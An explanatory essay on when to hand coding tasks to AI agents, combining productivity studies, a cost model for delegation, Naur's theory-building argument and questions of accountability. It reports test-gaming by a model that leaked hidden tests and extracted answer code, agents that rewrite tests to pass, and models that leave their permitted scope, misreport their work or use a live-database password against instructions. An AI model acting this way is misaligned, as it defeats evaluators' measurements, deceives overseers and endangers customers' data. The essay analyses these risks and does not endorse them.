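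Use of AI tools has kept growing. In the 2025 survey, 47 percent of respondents used them daily, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites over 70 percent from the 2026 edition. Wu and colleagues report that the share using agents was 31 percent in 2025 and 59 percent in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. But Our World in Data notes that the survey isn't a random sample and that its question about AI use changed in 2026, so part of the rise may come from the new wording.

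Use can rise while trust falls because reliance and trust are different things, as Lee and See pointed out. Falling trust might mean that people's trust is better calibrated, if they had expected too much and then met the tools' mistakes, or worse calibrated, because the tools were improving over the same period. We can't tell which from a question about the accuracy of AI tools in general.

### Do developers know how much agents help them?

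METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, has run two relevant trials (METR 2026). In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether to allow AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed the tools had made them faster.

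AI tools have changed a great deal since this trial, so its measure of them is out of date, but it remains good evidence about self-reports. The participants knew their projects well and had just done the work, yet on average they were wrong even about whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down. However, someone can misjudge how long a job took and still judge correctly whether the code works.

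METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the newcomers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

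METR calls these data an unreliable signal, mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, because it could be assigned to the group where AI was forbidden. AI would save the most time on tasks like that, so leaving them out makes the tools look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Participants who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

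METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 20 percent speed-up using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a large one.

The people who refused gave up paid work to avoid working without AI again, which suggests that they rely on it. But the participants in the first trial also thought that AI was helping them, so this enthusiasm doesn't by itself show that AI helps.

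### A company that doubled its output

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it is added to the project.

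By April 2026, the 564 developers who were active for at least three months averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so they hadn't simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

AI doesn't account for the whole rise. He et al. compared each developer's work with their own earlier work and with colleagues' work in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI produced a 46 percent increase. Two other methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at 14 to 18 percent, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

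Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a review that included a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

These shares don't show how much the totals changed. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99 (32 percent of 310). So roughly nine times as many changes went through without a person looking at them. The number that received a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were doing more than before, but their work grew much less than the number of pull requests.

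No obvious harm followed this reduction in checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. The reduction may therefore have been sensible, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects. Developers reverse a change only when someone notices that it is wrong.

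Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on whether AI-written code gets less scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared projects from 224 organizations working on AI and found that people reviewed changes with traces of AI less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people produced it. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent of 239 respondents said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common.

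### What surveys, logs and trials can show about calibrated trust

None of these studies measured both how reliable an agent was on a particular kind of task and how much people relied on it for that task, so none can show directly whether people's trust was calibrated.

Surveys are the only direct source on what people believe and why they act as they do. For example, half of the respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. But people estimate quantities poorly, and METR (2026) calls this the most serious problem with surveys in introducing a later one of its own. A developer who says she "often" approves commands without reading them may be wrong about how often, and she can't report the harmful ones she failed to notice.

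Usage logs record what people did, on a larger scale than any survey can. They can show that approval became automatic or that a reviewer left no comment, but not whether the reviewer read the code. They also don't usually show whether the agent was right. Interrupting 9 percent of turns would be excellent if those were exactly the turns that went wrong, but alarming if 30 percent of turns went wrong.

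Trials can show cause and effect if participants accept the conditions. METR's trials measured time, so they test developers' beliefs about speed, not their choice of what to check. To test whether trust is calibrated, researchers would mix harmful and harmless requests in a copy of a project and count how many of each kind people approved. They could show some participants a preview of what each action would change, to test whether previews improve decisions, as Wu and colleagues expect.

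The developer can try this on a small scale. She can go back through the afternoon's log, read the commands she approved without looking, and count how many she would have refused.

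## How should one decide what to hand to an agent?

The developer can learn how often her quick approvals go wrong by counting the commands she should have refused. But to judge whether she would have done better to write the migration herself, she has to compare the time each choice takes and the harm its mistakes cause, including mistakes that nobody catches.

### A rule for one job

Doing the schema change by hand would take her H minutes. If she hands it to the agent, she always spends some time on briefing (B) and on checking the result (V, for verification). With probability p the work is right, and she has nothing more to do. If it is wrong, her check catches the mistake with probability d, and fixing it costs R. Otherwise she misses the mistake, and it causes a loss of L. So the average cost of delegating is:

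B + V + (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)L]

She should delegate if this is less than H.

Suppose H is 180 minutes. Briefing takes 10 minutes, and in 30 minutes she can read the script and run it once on a test database. The agent gets this kind of job right 80 percent of the time, her check catches 90 percent of its mistakes, and fixing one takes 120 minutes. If the shop has a recent backup, a missed mistake might cost 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. In 100 such jobs she would expect 80 to go well, 18 mistakes that she catches and two that she misses. The average cost per job is:

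10 + 30 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 81.6 minutes

That is well under 180 minutes, so she should delegate. Without a backup, the staff might need 10,000 minutes, about four working weeks, to write to customers and re-enter their names. The agent is as good as before, but the expected time for delegating rises to 261.6 minutes, so she should do the job herself. If she could catch 99 percent of the mistakes by checking for 90 minutes, the expected time would fall to 143.8 minutes, and delegating would be better again.

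| Loss from a missed mistake | Delegate, 30-minute check | Delegate, 90-minute check | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minutes | 81.6 | 125.8 | 180 |
| 10,000 minutes | 261.6 | 143.8 | 180 |

The longer check wastes 44 minutes when there is a backup and saves almost two hours when there isn't. With these numbers, it starts to save time when a missed mistake would take up more than about 3,450 minutes.

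So far the comparison assumes that the developer never makes a mistake herself. Let m be the probability that her script contains a mistake she doesn't notice. Doing the job by hand then takes H + mL minutes on average. If m is 2 percent and there is no backup, that is 380 minutes, which is worse than delegating with even the short check. The two options break even when m is about 0.8 percent, or one bad migration in 120. She is unlikely to know her record that precisely, but she shouldn't assume that doing the job by hand is the safe choice.

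The average in this calculation also gives a 2 percent chance of losing 10,000 minutes the same weight as a certain loss of 200. A shop that couldn't survive the larger loss has good reason to spend more on avoiding it than the average alone would justify.

### Where understanding, learning and trust come in

Whether the agent understands the code matters mainly for estimating p in unfamiliar cases. She can estimate p for routine edits from similar past work. But she has almost no such record for the nightly report, so she would like to know whether the model has sound circuitry for code like this.

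She may not need to know how often the agent is right, however. With a backup and the short check, delegating is worthwhile if the agent is right more than about 33 percent of the time. Without a backup, it has to be right more than 87 percent of the time with the short check, or 63 percent with the longer one. Suppose she and her sceptical colleague disagree about whether p is nearer 60 or 95 percent. If she has a backup, she should delegate on either estimate. If she doesn't, she should delegate only if p is nearer 95 percent.

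Mistakes are also harder for her to catch in unfamiliar code. If p and d were both 50 percent for the nightly report, delegating would take 320 minutes even with a backup. She would also be more likely to make a mistake herself, so her best first step might be to learn how the report works before anybody changes it.

Learning can raise p from one job to the next. Suppose a note about the newsletter raises p from 80 to 90 percent on similar jobs. The note then saves about 21 minutes per job with a backup and about 111 without one. If it takes ten minutes to write, it saves more time than that on the first job, provided the software loads it. If she has to repeat the correction in every session, that time is added to B each time. People often give a junior colleague a job they could do faster themselves, because the colleague will be better at it next year. With an agent, this is a good reason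 only if something outside the session preserves the improvement.

Trust matters here because the loss can fall on other people. Suppose that without a backup, only 1,000 of the 10,000 minutes lost would be the developer's, and the rest would be her colleagues' and customers'. If she counts only her own time, she gets 81.6 minutes and delegates with a short check. If she counts everyone's, she gets 261.6. A contract might make the vendor pay for part of the loss, but that would only shift it. The customers gave their names to the shop and probably don't know that it uses an agent. They are relying on the developer to count their losses, and she can clearly betray them, which is not clear of the agent.

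### Doing the task and staying within it

Delegated work can go wrong in two different ways. An agent asked to repair the code that feeds a newsletter may be unable to do it, or it may rewrite the newsletter's test until the test passes, which the user never asked it to do.

METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR usually reports a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with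 the same software. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Its measured ability depended enormously on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
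| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions because of their review.)

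The developer has the same problem when she estimates p. Suppose the agent did 14 of 20 jobs properly, failed at two, and changed the tests to make them pass in the other four. Its success rate is 90 percent if she counts those four as successes, 70 percent if she counts them as failures and 87.5 percent if she leaves them out. She asked for working code, so she should count them as failures. But they don't show that the agent couldn't have done the work, and a stricter instruction about tests might help more than a better model. Leaving them out would be the worst choice if the agent mostly takes shortcuts on hard jobs, because she would lose her evidence about those jobs. METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks after it discarded the runs that involved cheating.

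An agent can also do the task correctly but cause damage outside it. If s is the chance of such an action and X is the damage in minutes, she should add sX to the expected time for delegating. With a backup and the short check, a 2 percent chance of 5,000 minutes' damage adds 100 minutes and brings the total to 181.6, just above the time needed to do the job by hand. Denying the agent access to the live database reduces sX, but reading the finished script more carefully doesn't.

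A more capable agent won't necessarily stay within its task more reliably. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported on a test of whether models go beyond the authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But in simulated cyberattack tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra left its permitted scope more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. An agent's good behavior on one test of limits is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

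OpenAI then decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. For the developer, such a model would raise both p and s. It would also lower d if she relied on its reports to find mistakes.

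Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when the agent meets an obstacle. An agent that asks about every obstacle takes up the developer's time, but one that never asks may get around an obstacle that somebody put there for a reason. The right balance depends on the job. The developer might want an agent to persist when it is tracing how the report gets its data, but to ask before every step when it has access to customer records.

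Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the faults of 6.1 may have little to do with what developers use now. After an update, though, a developer has reason to test whether the agent respects limits as well as how skilled it is. She could give it a task in a copy of the project that requires editing a protected file, and see whether it stops.

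### Making mistakes cheaper

Programmers had to cope with unreliable work long before they had agents, and their ordinary methods improve particular numbers in the rule.

Automated tests raise d and often reduce V, because a computer can repeat them in seconds. The developer could write a test with a few customers, including María García López and someone who has only one name. She should decide the expected results herself. If the agent writes both the script and the test, it may assume in both that the family name is López, and the test will pass despite the mistake.

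Making changes in small steps also helps. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), an article by a programmer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an agent that tried to convert all the components of a user interface at once instead of starting with one. The article sorts agents' mistakes by how far their effects spread, and those that spread furthest also take longest to find. Code that doesn't run is the least serious, because the developer notices at once. Other mistakes cause trouble for the team over the following days. When a build ran out of memory, for example, the agent raised the memory limit without checking why the build needed so much. The most insidious mistakes, such as duplicating something the project already contains, make the code harder to change and may stay hidden for months. Agents have improved a lot since March 2025, but the classification still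 shows why a single value of d is too crude, since a developer may catch nearly every script that crashes but very few unnecessary duplicates.

She could divide the schema change like this:

1. Add the two new columns and leave `full_name` alone.
2. Make the shop's code write new and edited names to both the old and the new columns.
3. Copy the existing names across and compare the results with the originals.
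4. Switch the code that reads names to the new columns, one part at a time, with the nightly report on its own.
5. Drop `full_name` once the database's records show that nothing has read it for several weeks.

The original names stay in place during the first four steps, so the shop can go back to them. A short check is enough for most of that work, and she can save the long check for the script that drops the column. But this approach takes more briefing, and the database holds every name twice for several weeks.

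Reversibility lowers L, and it can save more time than careful reading. If making and testing a backup takes 15 minutes and cuts the possible loss from 10,000 minutes to 1,000, the expected total for delegating with the short check falls from 261.6 minutes to 96.6, including the time for the backup. The 90-minute check reduced it only to 143.8. But a backup helps only if somebody notices the damage while the backup still exists, and a badly split family name might go unnoticed for longer. A backup also can't recall an email that the agent sent to every customer.

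### The program in the programmer's head

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that code and documents are secondary. On this view, the rule overlooks the main product because it treats a job as finished once the code is right.

He took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory of an activity can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the world and why that part is the way it is. She can also see how to fit a requested change into the existing design. The developer has a theory of the nightly report in this sense if she knows why it assembles its query from fragments, which columns the accountant uses, and where a second name column would fit.

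Naur's evidence came from two projects. In one, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. B had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and advice from A. Even so, B several times proposed patches that made no use of facilities the documentation discussed at length, and that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. A's members saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

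The other project was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. Programmers who had worked on it for years found faults using little besides the annotated code and what they already knew. Other programmers, who ran particular installations and had documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, regularly had problems that the first group could easily solve.

Naur said a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought rebuilding the theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible", and a new team would usually do better to throw the code away and start again.

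A coding agent in a new session is much like a programmer who has inherited a dead program. It has the code and the documents, but often nobody to explain them. It may add patches that work but damage the design, as group B nearly did. If the developer has also stopped following the code, nobody is there to notice the damage, as group A did.

Two projects, however, are weak evidence for a claim of impossibility. Naur also argued more generally that adapting a program requires seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that no set of rules can capture such resemblances. This is a good argument against a machine that follows written rules, but a much weaker one against language models, which learn resemblances from examples. By Ryle's standard, an agent that can repair the nightly report, explain the repair and answer questions about it has at least part of a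 theory. It lacks whatever nobody wrote down, such as what the accountant said at lunch, and it may lose what it does have when the session ends.

The developer can also include in the rule the time she will lose later if she no longer has her own theory of the program. With a backup, delegating saves her about 98 minutes today. But if she no longer knows how the report works, and each of the next five changes to it takes her 20 minutes longer, she loses 100 minutes.

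### What people learn when AI writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment to test whether people learn less when AI helps them write code. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes the experiment. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone built two features with Trio, but only one of the two groups had an AI assistant, which could see the participant's code and would write the correct solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz.

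Participants who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be chance. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Participants without AI had run into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught them how to debug. If so, AI help that prevents mistakes also makes people worse at catching them later, and a developer who delegates everything could gradually lose the ability that made it safe to delegate. In the rule, this lowers d. If the developer's short check caught only 80 percent of mistakes instead of 90, delegating without a backup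 would take 459 minutes instead of 262.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and found six patterns of use. The four people who let the AI write everything were the fastest, but they were in one of the groups that averaged under 40 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves were the second fastest and averaged at least 65 percent. Two people had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they also scored well. But these groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

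The trial's participants were learning something new with a chat assistant, whereas the developer uses an agent on a database she already knows. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show how much they would know after a year. Anthropic expects agents to affect skills more, which is plausible because agents leave people less to do, but the trial didn't test this. If she wants to keep her theory of the nightly report, she could predict which parts will break and write them down before reading the agent's answer, or repair one of those parts by hand.

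### Code that developers have never read

A natural reply is that programmers have always relied on code they don't understand. The developer has never read the source code of her database software or operating system. Terrible Software's *AI Is Breaking This Thing We Call Trust*, a blog post about working with colleagues who use AI, concedes that engineers have long copied code from Stack Overflow without understanding it. Even Naur accepted that a dead program can keep doing useful work.

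This reply is right that an individual developer can't be expected to have a theory of everything her program depends on. But the database software's maintainers have a theory of it and can fix it, and thousands of other users have probably already met its worst faults. The agent's repair to the nightly report has one user and no maintainer except her. Willison's comparison with another team's service has the same limit, because the other team can answer questions about it.

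Only some of the agent's code needs someone who will understand it for years. The script that copies the names will run once on the live database, so she can forget how it works the next day, but it needs a close check because a mistake could do so much damage. The repaired report is less dangerous, but somebody will have to change it again when the accountant wants something new. So the code that most needs checking may not be the code she most needs to understand later.

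### Who is accountable?

The Terrible Software post describes how its writer once merged an AI-written fix without understanding it. The fix was correct, but the writer "hadn't done the work to know that", so a colleague who relied on the approval was relying on a check that never took place. Reviewers used to assume that whoever sent the code had at least read it. Now the writer often starts a review by asking whether the sender understands the change at all, which means redoing part of the sender's work.

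The post proposes that putting one's name on work should mean understanding it and standing behind it. A reviewer can't learn from "Claude wrote it" what the author checked. Taken strictly, that standard would rule out much of what the delegation rule recommends, since the rule often favors a short check. But the post also says that the evidence should be proportional to the risk, and that "I haven't verified all this yet" is useful information. On that reading, the developer is accountable for choosing to delegate, for checking as closely as the possible loss requires, and for telling her colleagues what she didn't check. If she does this and one of the two mistakes in a hundred gets through, she still has to help repair the damage, but she hasn't been careless.

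Naur wanted employers to treat the programmer as a responsible manager of an activity in which the computer is only one part, and to give her a permanent position and a professional's standing, because only she has the theory. His point also affects who is to blame for mistakes, since nobody can fairly hold her responsible for a check she had no time to make. A manager who sets a target that leaves ten minutes for each review largely determines d, and shares responsibility for the mistakes that get through.

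Responsibility is harder to divide when an agent goes beyond explicit instructions. Suppose she told it to use only the test database, and it found the password for the live one in a settings file and ran the script there. She gave a clear instruction, and the vendor sold a product that didn't follow it. But someone at the shop left the password where the agent could read it, and if the vendor had warned users that the model sometimes goes beyond its instructions, the shop had reason to move the password first. The shop and the vendor may argue for months about how to split the cost. María García López didn't choose the agent, the vendor or the deadline. She gave her name to the shop, so the shop has to put it right, and it can settle the cost with the vendor afterwards.
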